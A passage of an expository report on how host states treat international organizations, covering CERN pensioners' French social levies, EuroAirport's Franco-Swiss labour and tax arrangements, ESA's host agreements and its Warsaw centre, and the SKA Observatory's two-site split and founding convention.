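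Since 2019, France has exempted people from the 9.7% in CSG and CRDS on asset income if they belong to the health insurance of another EEA state or Switzerland and not to a compulsory French scheme. They still pay a separate levy of 7.5%. On 10,000 euros of rent, the exemption saves 970 euros and the levy is 750 euros.

The wording does not fit CERN well, because its health scheme does not belong to any state. In practice, France seems to apply the exemption more widely. In its guide, the CERN pensioners' association GAC-EPA (2025) tells people who receive only CERN pensions to tick the exemption boxes.

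Pensioners who also receive a French pension are in a worse position, because a few years in a French job can bring them into the French health system. France then charges the social levies on their CERN pensions as well. At the full rate of 9.1%, the levies on an annual CERN pension of 50,000 euros would be 4,550 euros, even if the French pension was much smaller than that. Lower rates apply to people with modest incomes.

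Some of these pensioners escape the levies because the local health insurance office wrongly certifies that they are outside the French system. GAC-EPA (2025) calls this a recurrent error and warns members that relying on the certificate is risky. In 2016, the Staff Association reported talks between CERN and France about the levies on pensions. The 2025 guidance still distinguishes between people with only a CERN pension and those who also have a French one.

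### An engineer in France with a spouse working in Geneva

In this example, an Italian couple live in Saint-Genis-Pouilly, just inside France. Marco is a CERN engineer in grade 6, and Giulia works for a private firm in Geneva. They have no children and jointly own a flat in Lyon, which brings in 20,000 euros a year after deductions.

Marco has an FI permit. Giulia needs a Swiss G permit for frontier workers, which requires the cantonal labour authority's approval. As an EU citizen, she should have little difficulty getting one. If she were Indian and lived in France on a special permit as Marco's wife, she should check whether she could get one before accepting the job. CAGI says that someone with a valid French residence permit can apply for a G permit, and that a spouse can too, but CERN says the special permit is not a basis for one.

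**Income tax.** CERN taxes Marco's pay internally. Geneva taxes Giulia's pay at source, meaning her employer deducts the tax each month. The neighbouring canton of Vaud is one of eight whose frontier workers pay income tax in France instead, according to the Haute-Savoie prefecture (2022).

The couple must also declare Giulia's pay in France, and France gives them a credit equal to the French tax on it. Suppose her taxable pay is about 56,000 francs, or 60,000 euros at the rate of 1.07 in GAC-EPA's *Swiss Franc Exchange Rate for 2025 Tax Return in France*. With the rent, their taxable income is 80,000 euros, on which a couple would owe about 10,208 euros in French tax. Giulia's pay is three-quarters of that income, so the credit covers three-quarters of the tax, or 7,656 euros, and they pay the remaining 2,552 euros.

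Without Giulia's job, they would owe no income tax on the rent. France does not tax her pay but counts it when setting the rate, which raises the rate on the rent. Marco's pay does not affect the rate. If France also counted 80,000 euros of CERN pay, the tax on the same rent would rise to about 4,276 euros.

Marco's job may still affect the tax that Geneva deducts from Giulia's salary. The Canton of Geneva's *Declaration for the collection of taxation at source* (2026) requires her to tell her employer within 14 days if her husband starts or stops working, because this can change her tax code. She should ask the canton how it treats an exempt CERN salary.

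Marco belongs to CERN's health insurance scheme, while Giulia can choose between Swiss and French insurance, and her choice affects the tax on the rent from the flat. If she takes Swiss insurance and the tax office accepts Marco's CERN cover, they owe only the 7.5% levy on the rent, or 1,500 euros. If she takes French insurance, they also owe the CSG and CRDS on her half of the rent, which adds 970 euros. The premiums will probably matter more than this difference, but the couple should compare both premiums and levies.

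Since 1 January 2026, Giulia can do up to 40% of her work in a calendar year from home in France, equivalent to two days of a five-day week, and still pay tax on all of her salary in Switzerland. Forvis Mazars' *Key administrative requirements for cross-border remote work* explains the rule, which comes from a change to the Franco-Swiss tax treaty. In April 2026, France and Switzerland signed a further memorandum on how their tax authorities should handle these cases, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Switzerland, France Sign MoU on MAP Concerning Cross-Border Workers* (2026). Marco's income tax is the same whichever side of the border he works on.

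If Marco's contract ends, he must return his FI permit, but as an EU citizen he does not need to apply to the prefecture to stay in France. Giulia can keep her job in Geneva. If Marco receives unemployment benefits from CERN, the couple must declare them in France. The benefits are taxable there and will also raise the tax rate on the rent.

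## EuroAirport and its Swiss sector on French soil

EuroAirport Basel-Mulhouse-Freiburg lies wholly in France, so no border crosses the site to mark where Swiss law begins. France and Switzerland had to define the Swiss sector in a treaty. The treaty covered customs in detail but left most questions of labour law and tax open, which led to disputes decades later.

### Why Basel built its airport in France

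The Swiss authorities realized in the 1930s that Basel's aerodrome, Sternenfeld, would soon be too small, according to Senator Capo-Canellas's 2017 report to the French Senate, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des finances*. The war interrupted talks with France about a joint airport on the French side of the border. The talks resumed in May 1945, and the first buildings opened a year later, 3.5 kilometres from Basel. The two states did not sign a treaty until 4 July 1949.

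Under EuroAirport's 1949 treaty, the *Convention franco-suisse relative à la construction et à l'exploitation de l'aéroport*, France provided the land and Switzerland paid for the initial construction. Switzerland could require the airport to spend up to two-thirds of this money on Swiss staff and contractors.

A Franco-Swiss public establishment, a state body with its own legal personality, runs the airport. Each country appoints eight of the 16 board members, and two Germans attend as advisers. The chair and the director must have different nationalities, and each must have a deputy of the other nationality. The chair has the casting vote, but both governments must approve the budget and major building plans. The two governments share operating surpluses and losses in proportion to each country's traffic.

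The establishment does not have CERN's immunity from the courts. The French government appoints the airport commandant, who directs the technical services and must apply French law.

### French law and the Swiss exceptions

Under Article 6 of the convention, only French law applies inside the airport, including the Swiss sector, except where the convention or its annexes expressly provide otherwise.

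The main exceptions concern customs and border checks. The convention divides the airport into a French sector, a Swiss sector and a common sector that includes the runways. A fenced road links the Swiss sector to the border. Ordinary travellers can use it, unlike CERN's tunnel, and neither country normally checks them where the road crosses the border.

Suppose a passenger flies in from London and leaves through the Swiss sector. French customs officers may watch her between the aircraft and the Swiss zone, but France charges no duties on her luggage. Swiss law applies once the Swiss check begins or she tries to avoid it. If Swiss officers find undeclared goods, they can seize them and take them to Switzerland. But if someone steals her suitcase in the arrivals hall, French criminal law applies, because the theft is unrelated to the Swiss check. French law also applies to the airport's shops.

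Both countries' customs officers may carry out checks in the common sector. If both want to seize the same goods, the exporting country has priority. A commission of three French and three Swiss members deals with practical problems, and either government can take a dispute about the convention to the International Court of Justice.

Switzerland also has traffic rights, which allow it to authorize airlines to fly between the Swiss sector and other countries. According to Capo-Canellas, about 90% of passengers in 2016 travelled under Swiss traffic rights.

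### If either state withdraws

Either government can end the convention by giving notice at least six months before the end of a financial year. If Switzerland withdraws, France keeps the works built under the original plans without paying for them. If France withdraws, it must compensate Switzerland for what Switzerland paid for, less depreciation of at least 2% a year. If Switzerland had paid 100 million Swiss francs for a hall 20 years earlier, France would owe at most 60 million.

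If one state seriously breaches the convention, the other can withdraw with only three months' notice. The financial rules then apply as if the state at fault had withdrawn.

France can also suspend the convention by written notice in wartime, during a state of siege or for reasons of national security. It must then pay to maintain the airport. Switzerland has no such right, so France has a stronger legal position in a crisis, even though the two countries are equal on the board.

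### Swiss contracts and the ruling of 2010

The airport had 126 firms in 2016, three-quarters of them in the Swiss sector. The site had about 6,400 jobs, including 2,000 in aircraft maintenance. Firms in the Swiss and common sectors had based their employment practices on Swiss law since the airport opened. This generally meant longer hours and easier dismissal than under French law, but also higher pay.

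The convention made no exception for these contracts. A 1960 amendment let the governments agree on exceptions to French law in only two employment matters: social security and the right of foreigners to work. They reached an agreement on social security in 2003. Working hours, pay and dismissal remained under Article 6.

On 29 September 2010, the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for civil and employment cases, ruled that French labour law applied in the Swiss sector. An employer could no longer rely on a contract that named Swiss law.

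This could be expensive for employers. Suppose a mechanic earns 6,000 francs a month and her employer dismisses her for economic reasons after eight years. Swiss law would normally give her a notice period but no severance pay. French law now gives at least a quarter of a month's pay for each of the first ten years, or 12,000 francs in her case. She might also claim overtime pay for every hour beyond 35 a week.

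Some employers threatened to leave. Although a maintenance firm cannot easily move an existing hangar, it can build its next one elsewhere. France had reason to take the threat seriously because French employees received about two-thirds of all the pay at the airport.

### The method agreement

On 22 March 2012, representatives of France, Switzerland and the airport signed an agreement on how employers and employees should negotiate their contracts. *Accord de méthode*, a letter from the Basel chamber of commerce (HKBB), gives the date and the signatories. Firms and employees, or their representatives, also signed to confirm their support. The agreement therefore relies on employers and workers' representatives, although they did not make it alone.

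The Swiss Federal Administration's *Accord de méthode* accepts that the firms' existing practice protects employees as well overall as French law does, partly because of their high salaries. On that basis, employers and employees may agree on contracts that follow this practice, within certain limits. The agreement does not declare that Swiss labour law applies.

The parties can set working hours and vary them with the workload, within the EU's maximum limits. A single monthly salary is enough if it covers any overtime premium due under French law. For a 42-hour week, French law normally requires the equivalent of 43.75 hours of ordinary pay, because it adds 25% for the last seven hours.

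An employer planning collective dismissals must consult the staff on how to avoid them and find other jobs for those affected. EuroAirport's *Accord relatif à la procédure de licenciement collectif* (2020), a model agreement for firms, puts the labour office of the canton of Basel-Stadt in charge of the procedure. The office informs the French authorities and involves them as far as possible. A firm with 200 employees would have to follow this procedure if it planned to dismiss 20 within 30 days. Contracts may not end until at least 30 days after the firm has notified the Basel office.

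Under the model, any French severance pay due after a collective dismissal also counts as already included in the employee's gross salary and any payment under a social plan. If the mechanic were dismissed this way, her employer could argue that it had already paid her the 12,000 francs in severance through her salary over eight years.

In individual disputes, the parties should first try to settle the matter themselves and then go to joint mediation. Basel-Stadt and the French labour authorities each appoint two of the four mediators. Mediation is free and normally ends after three meetings.

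The agreement does not cover airlines, which follow international rules on labour law.

### How far the method agreement protects employers

The method agreement does not amend Article 6, and unlike the convention, it has no ratification clause. A French court would therefore have good reason to treat it as evidence of what the governments and firms intended rather than as an exception to French law.

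Its best legal argument comes from Rome I, the EU regulation under which employees generally keep the protection of the law of the country where they usually work. But if the contract has closer links with another country, that country's law applies. The method agreement therefore refers to the firms' closer links with Switzerland, and EuroAirport's *Nachtrag zum Arbeitsvertrag* (2020), a model addendum to employment contracts, refers to Rome I.

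This argument is more convincing for some employees than for others. An accountant who lives in Basel and often works at her firm's Swiss head office has stronger links with Switzerland than a mechanic who lives in Mulhouse and spends every working day in a hangar at the airport. A court would have to look at each contract and could not decide the matter on the two governments' general statement alone. Employers would also have to explain why Article 6, which makes French law the only law on the site, did not settle the case.

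The claim that conditions are equivalent overall could also fail because a court might examine each right separately. It might decide that a high salary does not replace severance pay, especially if the contract never showed how much of the salary was for that purpose.

Mediation also leaves both sides free to take these claims to court, as EuroAirport's *Règlement relatif à l'instance de médiation* (2020) confirms, and the mediators cannot impose a settlement.

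In practice, the agreement probably protects firms better from inspectors than from their own employees. Both states' labour inspectors must take the firms' established practice into account, which makes a French campaign against Swiss contracts unlikely. But an employee who has lost her job has less reason to avoid challenging her Swiss contract. The agreement remains in use, and EuroAirport's *Legal bases* lists it and its model documents alongside the convention and the tax agreement.

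### Sixty years without a tax agreement

Under an annex to the 1949 convention, the governments were also to agree later on how French taxes applied to the airport, airlines and construction firms. They made a few temporary or partial arrangements but reached no general agreement.

The establishment and most firms in the Swiss sector concluded that they owed no French tax until the governments agreed. The establishment paid no company tax until 2015. Some firms may not have paid tax on their airport profits in either country. According to Capo-Canellas, this had no legal basis, and France tolerated it mainly to preserve good relations with Switzerland. The French tax administration cited practical obstacles: firms were reluctant to answer its questions, and it had little means of getting information from Switzerland or collecting tax there.

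The airline Crossair, which later became Swiss International Air Lines, tested the firms' argument in court. It maintained aircraft and trained pilots for other companies in the Swiss sector, and France had taxed the profits. On 31 July 2009, the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled against the airline. It held that ordinary French tax law applied because no express exception was in force. Fourteen months later, the Court of Cassation reached a similar result on labour law.

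Company tax payments from the Swiss sector then rose quickly, and by 2016 they were about 32 times as high as in 2010. But the uncertainty was delaying investment, and the governments reopened negotiations. They signed an agreement on 23 March 2017:

| Tax or charge | Which rules apply | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|
| Company tax on the airport's own profits | French | French local authorities receive the first 3.2 million euros; France and Switzerland split the rest equally |
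| Company tax on firms in the Swiss sector | French, together with the Franco-Swiss tax treaty | France |
| Value added tax in the Swiss sector | Swiss | Switzerland |
| Local business taxes on eligible firms in the Swiss sector | Swiss capital tax instead of French local taxes | Basel-Stadt |
| Passenger charge on airlines with Swiss traffic rights | A special French charge | French civil aviation authority |

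In 2016, the establishment's company tax was 6.9 million euros. Under the agreement's formula, local authorities would receive 3.2 million of this, and France and Switzerland 1.85 million each.

Exempting the Swiss sector from EU rules on value added tax required the EU's permission, because the airport is in an EU member state. The European Commission received France's request in September 2015, and the Council of the European Union authorized the exception in February 2017. For this tax, the Swiss sector no longer counts as part of an EU state. The standard Swiss rate was 8% in 2017 and has been 8.1% since 2024, compared with 20% in France. Capo-Canellas considered this a clear advantage for the firms, especially for construction. The advantage is smaller than the difference in rates, though, because businesses can usually reclaim the tax they pay to suppliers.

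The passenger charge pays for the French authority's safety oversight and other public services at the airport, which had cost about 6 million euros a year, with airlines contributing nothing. In 2017, France set the charge at 1.73 euros per departing passenger, while the ordinary civil aviation tax at other French airports was 4.48 euros for flights within Europe.

To qualify for the exemption from French local taxes, a firm must be registered and resident for tax purposes in Switzerland, and its work must relate to aviation or the normal running of the airport. Firms that were already there on 23 January 2016 do not have to prove this. If Switzerland does not tax a firm's capital, France can charge local taxes again.

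The French local authorities gave up potential income. The governments based the payment of 3.2 million euros on what the authorities had received in 2015 and 2016, when most firms were not paying local taxes. The payment can rise with inflation but not with the number of firms. The local authorities supported the agreement because they preferred a predictable payment to taxes they had mostly failed to collect.

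The agreement also leaves room for tax avoidance. A firm with offices in several countries could charge its airport branch high prices for internal services and so report less profit in France. Capo-Canellas urged the French tax administration to carry out the checks it had neglected for sixty years.

### Why CERN got a labour treaty and EuroAirport did not

France, Switzerland and CERN signed their labour treaties on 18 October 2010, 19 days after the Court of Cassation's ruling on EuroAirport. They changed the law by amending the 1965 convention, so French courts must respect the exception. At EuroAirport, the governments left the law unchanged and tried to show that Swiss practice could comply with it.

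Copying CERN's predominant-share rule would have made French law apply at EuroAirport, because all the work there takes place in France. The governments would instead have needed a treaty exempting the Swiss sector from French labour law. France would probably also have needed the EU's permission, a requirement that had already delayed the CERN treaties.

The method agreement took only 18 months from the ruling, which mattered when firms were threatening to leave. But the VAT exception shows that the EU was willing to treat the Swiss sector separately when France asked, so the governments could still try to negotiate a labour treaty. Workers' rights would be harder to settle than tax revenue. France and Switzerland can divide company tax between themselves because it is their revenue, but an employee who is owed severance pay or overtime can claim it in a French court as long as French law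 gives her the right.

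## The European Space Agency and its separate host agreements

The European Space Agency (ESA) develops and operates spacecraft for its 23 member states. Its establishments are far apart, so, unlike CERN, it can deal with each host government separately.

*European Space Agency*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, lists a staff of about 3,000 in 2025 and a budget of about 8.3 billion euros for 2026. In July 2026, Director General Josef Aschbacher put the number of people at about 6,500, according to RMF24's *Znamy lokalizację polskiego Centrum Europejskiej Agencji Kosmicznej*. His figure presumably includes contractors' employees who work at ESA's sites.

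### What each establishment does

ESA decides its policies and programmes in Paris, but its largest establishment is ESTEC in the Netherlands, according to ESA's *Establishments and facilities*. Germany hosts two centres.

| Establishment | Location | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | Paris, France | Policy and programme decisions |
| ESTEC | Noordwijk, Netherlands | Preparing and managing projects, testing spacecraft |
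| ESOC | Darmstadt, Germany | Controlling spacecraft in flight |
| EAC | Cologne, Germany | Training astronauts |
| ESRIN | Frascati, Italy | Earth observation |
| ESAC | Near Madrid, Spain | Space astronomy |
| ECSAT | Harwell, United Kingdom | Telecommunications and other applications |
| ESEC | Redu, Belgium | Space security and education |

Losing ESOC would be the most urgent problem, because spacecraft in flight need instructions from the ground. In March 2020, when the pandemic kept most staff out of the control centre, ESA put four solar-system missions on standby. Another site could take over only if it already had the control software, links to the ground stations and people who knew each spacecraft.

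ESTEC would probably take the longest to replace. Its test centre has a vacuum chamber big enough for a large satellite, and many of ESA's project teams work next to it. Satellites already in orbit would keep working without ESTEC, but ESA would have to delay new ones or test them elsewhere.

Much of the work at Harwell, Frascati and Madrid is managing programmes and handling data. Other centres could take it over if they had copies of the data and enough of the staff agreed to move. The Paris offices would also be fairly easy to move. However, the ESA Convention, published by the United Nations, places the headquarters in the Paris area, so a permanent move elsewhere would require an amendment.

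### The common floor

ESA's *Convention-Annex I* sets out the privileges and immunities that every member state must grant, whether or not it hosts an establishment. Most of them, including the internal tax on staff salaries, resemble those in CERN's Protocol.

The annex gives states slightly more freedom than CERN's Protocol in two respects. A state may take precautionary measures for its security without approaching ESA first. It may also count an exempt ESA salary when it sets the tax rate on a person's other income.

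ESA can transfer goods and services between its establishments free of charges and restrictions, which is especially important for an organization with separate sites. The annex also exempts goods that ESA, or someone acting for it, imports or exports for its official activities. These exemptions became more useful when the United Kingdom left the EU's customs union at the end of 2020 but remained in ESA. Via Satellite (2021) explained that they can also cover a product that a British contractor sends to a firm on the continent for an ESA programme. British customs can still set conditions.

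With its Council's approval, ESA may add to the annex through an agreement with one or more members. It can therefore improve its terms in one country without asking the other hosts to change theirs. In 2024, for example, Spain and ESA amended their 2012 agreement by an exchange of notes, according to the United Nations' *Agreement between the European Space Agency and the Kingdom of Spain*.

### The Dutch and British agreements

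The current agreement on ESTEC, which replaced one from 1999, is in the Dutch government's *Verdrag tussen het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden en het Europees Ruimte Agentschap* (2008). The British agreement, signed in 2013, covers Harwell and any other ESA site in the country. Its text is in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement between the United Kingdom and the European Space Agency* (2019).

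| Matter | Netherlands | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | ESA may build on the site and fence it, and normally owns what it builds | The UK provides and maintains the site and buildings free of charge |
| Police entry | Officials need permission from ESA's Director General or the head of ESTEC, but may presume it in an emergency | The same rule, with the head of the British site |
| ESA's own taxes | Exemptions or refunds, including for value added tax and taxes on energy and groundwater | Exemption from all direct and indirect taxes, including local business rates |
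| Tax on staff's other income | ESA pay does not affect the rate | No special rule, so Annex I lets the UK count ESA pay |
| Social security | Exemption while ESA has its own scheme or a comparable one, except for staff who take another job in the country | Exemption from all compulsory contributions |
| Disputes | Arbitration if talks fail | Arbitration if talks fail |
| Closure | Either side can end the agreement with three years' notice | The agreement lasts as long as ESA uses a British site, unless the UK leaves ESA or ESA dissolves |

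The rules on police entry are almost identical. Dutch detectives need permission to search an office at ESTEC, and the head of ESTEC must give their request "serious consideration". Firefighters can enter without waiting for an answer but must leave if ESA asks them to.

Dutch law applies inside ESTEC unless ESA's treaties provide otherwise, so ESA does not need CERN's predominant-share rule.

The British terms on premises are more generous, because the UK pays for the buildings as well as the land. But under the Dutch agreement, if the Netherlands later gives another international organization better terms, ESA can ask for talks about receiving the same.

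The largest difference concerns closure. If the Netherlands gave notice in October 2026, the three-year notice period would start on 1 January 2027 and the agreement would end at the close of 2029. The Netherlands needs to give only one year's notice if ESA has stopped using the site or evidently will stop. The British agreement gives neither side a right to end it by notice, but the two sides can agree to close a site. The UK then has the first option to buy equipment that ESA leaves behind, at no less than the market price. The two sides would settle compensation for the buildings separately.

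Under Article XXIV of the Convention, a host state that leaves ESA must compensate it for property lost on its territory, unless the two agree that ESA can keep using the property or continue some of its work there. Both host agreements provide for talks on such an arrangement and remain in force until the talks end.

ESA staff of grade A4 and above receive diplomatic privileges in both the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, unless they are nationals or permanent residents of the host country. In the Netherlands, their immunity from the courts covers only official acts. The British agreement extends it to private matters, except for motor accidents and traffic offences. A builder could therefore sue a senior manager at ESTEC over an unpaid bill, but a senior manager at Harwell could claim immunity unless the Director General waived it.

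According to an explanatory memorandum by the UK government (2024), the UK did not bring its agreement with ESA into force because the 2018 Order meant to implement it contained errors. The Order had limited senior staff's immunity to official acts. The government corrected this in March 2024 with a new Order that also covers an astronomy organization (*The European Organization for Astronomical Research in the Southern Hemisphere*, 2024). The agreement takes effect only once the UK notifies ESA that it has completed its procedures.

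In the meantime, the Harwell centre operated under a British Order of 1978, which gives effect to ESA's basic privileges. The centre still grew, and in July 2024 ESA and the UK Space Agency set a goal of at least 200 people there by the end of the decade. A host agreement probably makes a centre cheaper and easier to run, but ESA can evidently run a centre without one.

### Waite and Kennedy v. Germany

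Waite and Kennedy, two British programmers, began working at ESOC in Darmstadt in 1977. Outside firms employed them and hired out their services to ESA. When their contracts ended in 1990, the two men claimed they had become ESA employees under a German law on temporary agency work. Under that law, a business that uses workers from an unlicensed agency can become their employer.

Waite and Kennedy sued ESA in the German labour courts. ESA claimed immunity, and the courts declared the case inadmissible without deciding who had employed the men. The two then complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Germany had denied them access to a court. They had to bring the case against Germany because ESA is not a party to the European Convention on Human Rights.

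In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that immunity serves a legitimate purpose, but required the restriction on access to a court to be proportionate. It held that states cannot escape their human rights duties simply by giving powers and immunities to an organization. An important factor was therefore whether Waite and Kennedy had "reasonable alternative means" to protect their rights.

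The court found that the men had two other options. Since they claimed to be ESA employees, they could have gone to ESA's Appeals Board, which hears staff disputes and is independent of the agency. They could also have sought compensation from the firms that had hired them out. The court therefore found no violation, and it reached the same result that day in a similar case, *Beer and Regan* (European Court of Human Rights, 1999). The two decisions were the first by an international human rights court on this conflict, according to a book chapter on the cases, *Beer and Regan v Germany, App. No. 28934/95* (2016).

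Neither alternative was as good as a labour court. The Appeals Board was for staff, and ESA denied that Waite and Kennedy were staff, so they would first have had to prove that they were. A claim against the firms might have brought them money but not a job at ESA. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined cases before the European Court of Human Rights did, had been divided on the case. According to a dissent reproduced on the legal research site Lexploria, the immunity was disproportionate to the men's interest in having a court decide their claim.

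The court answered such criticism by saying that proportionality cannot be used to force an organization into national litigation over employment conditions. An alternative must therefore be reasonable, but it need not offer everything a national court could.

The test still gives ESA a reason to maintain its own procedures. Like CERN, it must already offer arbitration to its contractors and provide a way to settle staff disputes. Annex I offers less to people who are neither contractors nor staff. If ESA damages a neighbour's house, for example, only a member state can take the matter to ESA's arbitration tribunal under the annex. The neighbour would have to persuade a government to act or ESA to waive its immunity.

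All the countries with ESA establishments are parties to the European Convention on Human Rights, so their courts must take the same test into account. This gives people with claims against ESA a second minimum level of protection common to all these countries.

### Geographic return

Every member helps pay ESA's common costs and takes part in its mandatory activities, such as basic research. Members can choose which optional programmes to join and how much to contribute. Under a principle called geographic return, ESA tries to give each country's firms a share of its contracts that matches the country's share of the funding.

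Annex V of the Convention, which ESA publishes in the same booklet as the annex on privileges, measures the result with a return coefficient:

return coefficient = a country's share of contracts ÷ its share of contributions

ESA weights contracts by their technological interest, so that a country does not receive its whole share in routine work. A country's return coefficient is its share of the weighted contract value divided by its share of the funding, and the ideal is 1. If a country provides 5% of the money and ESA places contracts worth 800 million euros after weighting, the country's firms should receive about 40 million euros. If they received only 30 million, or 3.75% of the total, the coefficient would be 0.75.

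The rule gives countries without an establishment a practical reason to stay in ESA and keep paying. It also affects hosts, because a government that disrupted a centre on its territory could delay programmes its own firms depend on. The drawback is that ESA may have to choose a supplier partly for its nationality.

Geographic return spreads contracts among members, but it does not fully remove the advantage of hosting the largest centre, ESTEC. The Netherlands Space Office reports in *Industrial policy* that the Netherlands has won more than its proportional share of contracts for 15 years because ESTEC is there. It also mentions jobs in technology and support.

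This helps explain why governments improve their offers even to organizations they already host. In 2006, the Netherlands agreed to new privileges for ESTEC's staff and their families under a policy on attracting and hosting international organizations, according to the Tractatenblad's *Agreement between the Kingdom of the Netherlands and the European Space Agency*.

### The new centre in Warsaw

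In November 2025, ESA and Poland signed a letter of intent to work on a new centre for security. Seven Polish cities competed to host it, according to XYZ's *Space race ends*. On 13 July 2026, ESA and the Polish government announced that they had chosen Warsaw. It will be the first ESA centre outside the countries that founded the agency in 1975, as Poland joined in 2012.

ESA's new security centre in Warsaw will focus on civil security and resilience and work alongside the one in Belgium. Its work will include satellite communication and the use of satellite images to monitor crises, according to Notes from Poland's *Warsaw to host new European Space Agency security centre* (2026). ESA said in its announcement that it and Poland still had to complete the arrangements for operating the centre, and that some preparatory activities would start in 2027.

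Poland's most visible offer was money for ESA's programmes. It committed 731 million euros for 2026 to 2028, including nearly 550 million for optional programmes, according to PAP's *European Space Agency picks Warsaw as site of its Polish branch*. Defence24's *Warsaw to host ESA's new security centre* calls the commitment nearly four times the previous contribution, while XYZ says Poland more than doubled its payments. Over 100 million euros will go to European Resilience from Space, an ESA programme that combines countries' satellites for civilian and security uses.

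This money was not simply a payment for the centre, because much of it will be spent in Poland. Under geographic return, Polish firms should receive contracts roughly in proportion to Poland's contribution. But XYZ links the centre directly to the larger contribution, and Defence24 says that both sides gained, because ESA wanted a bigger role in European security. 24Kurier's *W Warszawie powstanie nowy ośrodek Europejskiej Agencji Kosmicznej* (2026) reports that Poland also plans to create a fund of half a billion zlotys for space firms and to support a network that includes the losing cities.

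The centre's purpose could raise a legal question that does not arise at most other ESA sites. The Convention limits ESA to peaceful purposes, yet PAP quotes Aschbacher as saying that the centre would support Polish industry and defence. Monitoring a flood clearly fits that limit, but giving the same images to an army during a conflict would be harder to justify, although ESA could argue that non-aggressive defence and crisis monitoring are peaceful.

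Annex I already binds Poland as a member, so the centre will have basic immunities even before Poland and ESA conclude a host agreement. The two would still need to settle who pays for the buildings, which taxes Poland refunds and how either side could close the centre. Poland can use the Dutch and British agreements as models, but it does not need either government's consent to offer ESA better terms.

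## The SKA Observatory and its telescopes in South Africa and Australia

The SKA Observatory (SKAO) is building two radio telescopes, SKA-Mid in South Africa's Northern Cape and SKA-Low in Western Australia. Its headquarters is at Jodrell Bank, near Manchester in England. Like the European Space Agency, the SKAO has a separate agreement with each host state. The telescopes are on two continents mainly because the SKAO's members wanted to keep both candidate sites in the project.

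### The contest for the site

The planners of the Square Kilometre Array (SKA) wanted one instrument, an array of many antennas that would work together as a single huge telescope by combining their signals. In 2006 they shortlisted two bids, one from Australia (later joined by New Zealand) and one from South Africa and its partner countries. Most people in the project expected Australia to win. Each country built a smaller telescope on its proposed site, ASKAP in Australia and MeerKAT in South Africa, which would be useful even if that country's bid failed.

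In February 2012, an expert committee of 12 recommended southern Africa as the SKA site (SKA Site Advisory Committee, 2012). It gave science and technology 75% of the weight, and matters such as law, customs, security and employment the other 25%. Out of 20 points, southern Africa received 10.40 and Australia and New Zealand received 9.60. The committee also compared costs, without scoring them, and again preferred southern Africa.

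Southern Africa's main advantages were a better layout for the most distant antennas and cheaper electricity, which mattered for a telescope expected to use 110 megawatts continuously. Australia and New Zealand led on all six non-scientific factors, partly because the African bid required coordinating the laws and procedures of several countries. The committee's chair, James Moran, later told the SKA's board that the bids would have tied if the weights had been 66% and 34%.

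The committee treated the SKA as a single instrument and did not consider dividing it between the two sites.

### The decision to split

Australia disputed the committee's findings. The board feared that the losing country would leave the project and take its money and its new telescope with it. In April 2012, the members asked a working group whether the SKA could use both sites. The group reported in May that using two sites would allow the planned science but had no scientific, technical, cost or operational advantage over using one. However, the SKA could take over ASKAP and MeerKAT in its first phase. Together with their infrastructure, these telescopes represented an investment of more than 300 million euros.

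*Dual sites for the SKA radio telescope* (Physics Today, 2012) reports that the members that had not bid to host the telescope, Canada, China, Italy, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, decided the matter on 25 May. A majority chose two sites, although China and Italy had said they would prefer one. In *Square Kilometre Array site decision*, South Africa's science minister, Pandor, stressed that the experts had preferred Africa and said that the members had split the project to be inclusive. CERN had avoided a similar choice in 1970 by building its new accelerator next to the old one.

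The split meant paying for roads, power and data links in two remote places. A 2009 estimate put the extra infrastructure at about 200 million euros. In 2012, planners expected costs to rise by about 10%. *Square Kilometre Array organization opts for dual-site solution* (Commissariat, 2012) gives a project cost of 1.5 billion, so the increase would be about 150 million.

In return, the SKA kept both governments in the project and gained MeerKAT. In 2014–15, to keep the first phase within 650 million euros, the members deferred the 60 new dishes they had promised Australia. These were to work with ASKAP, which remains a separate Australian telescope. The members also cut the number of new dishes planned for South Africa from 190 to 133 and halved the number of antenna stations planned for Australia to 512.

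Some participants also feared that the split would produce two national telescopes partly paid for by other countries. The working group therefore proposed one observatory to run both. A British company already managed the project, and the founding treaty later made Jodrell Bank the permanent headquarters, so the central management is in neither South Africa nor Australia.

### The founding convention

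Seven states signed the treaty in Rome on 12 March 2019. It could enter into force only after all three hosts and two other signatories had ratified it, so any host could have prevented the SKAO from starting. The treaty took effect on 15 January 2021. The British foreign ministry, the FCDO, keeps the official documents and published the text as *Convention Establishing the Square Kilometre Array Observatory* (2023).

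The Convention gives the SKAO its own legal personality and requires it to conclude an agreement with each host. Every member has one vote in the Council, but the majority depends on the decision:

| Decision | Vote needed |
|---|---|
| Most decisions | Two-thirds of the members voting |
| Budget | The same, plus two-thirds of the votes weighted by each member's share of the project |
| Host agreements, new members and funding schedules | Unanimity |
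| Changing a host state | Unanimity, then acceptance by every member |
| Expelling a member that breaks its obligations | Unanimity of the other members |

Abstentions are not counted, so they cannot block a unanimous vote. But changing a host requires amending the treaty, and every member has to accept an amendment, so South Africa could stop the others from replacing it as a host. The three hosts have much less power over ordinary decisions. If all 14 members vote, a proposal needs ten votes to pass, so the hosts would need two allies to block it.

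A funding schedule sets what each member pays, and the Council cannot raise a member's contribution without that member's agreement. Members receive observing time in proportion to their share. They should also receive contracts that broadly match their payments, a looser version of the European Space Agency's geographic return. If a host provides infrastructure for the first phase, the Council normally credits the value of that infrastructure towards what the host owes for building a later phase.

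No member can give notice of withdrawal before 15 January 2031. A member that gives notice would normally leave 12 months later, provided it had met its obligations, and would have no claim to the SKAO's property or to the money it had paid. The ten-year minimum protects the construction period, when a departure would do the most damage.

The Convention has no special rules for a host that withdraws. Unlike the European Space Agency's convention, it does not require a withdrawing host to pay compensation for lost property. If Australia withdrew, the fate of SKA-Low would depend largely on Australia's own agreement with the SKAO.

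### Three host agreements

The British agreement, published in FCDO's *Headquarters Agreement* (2021), was not yet in force at publication. The United Kingdom provides premises at Jodrell Bank, and the SKAO pays for services there. If the agreement conflicts with the Convention, the Convention prevails. At CERN, the host-state agreements prevail over the organization's convention, which gives France and Switzerland more freedom to set different terms.

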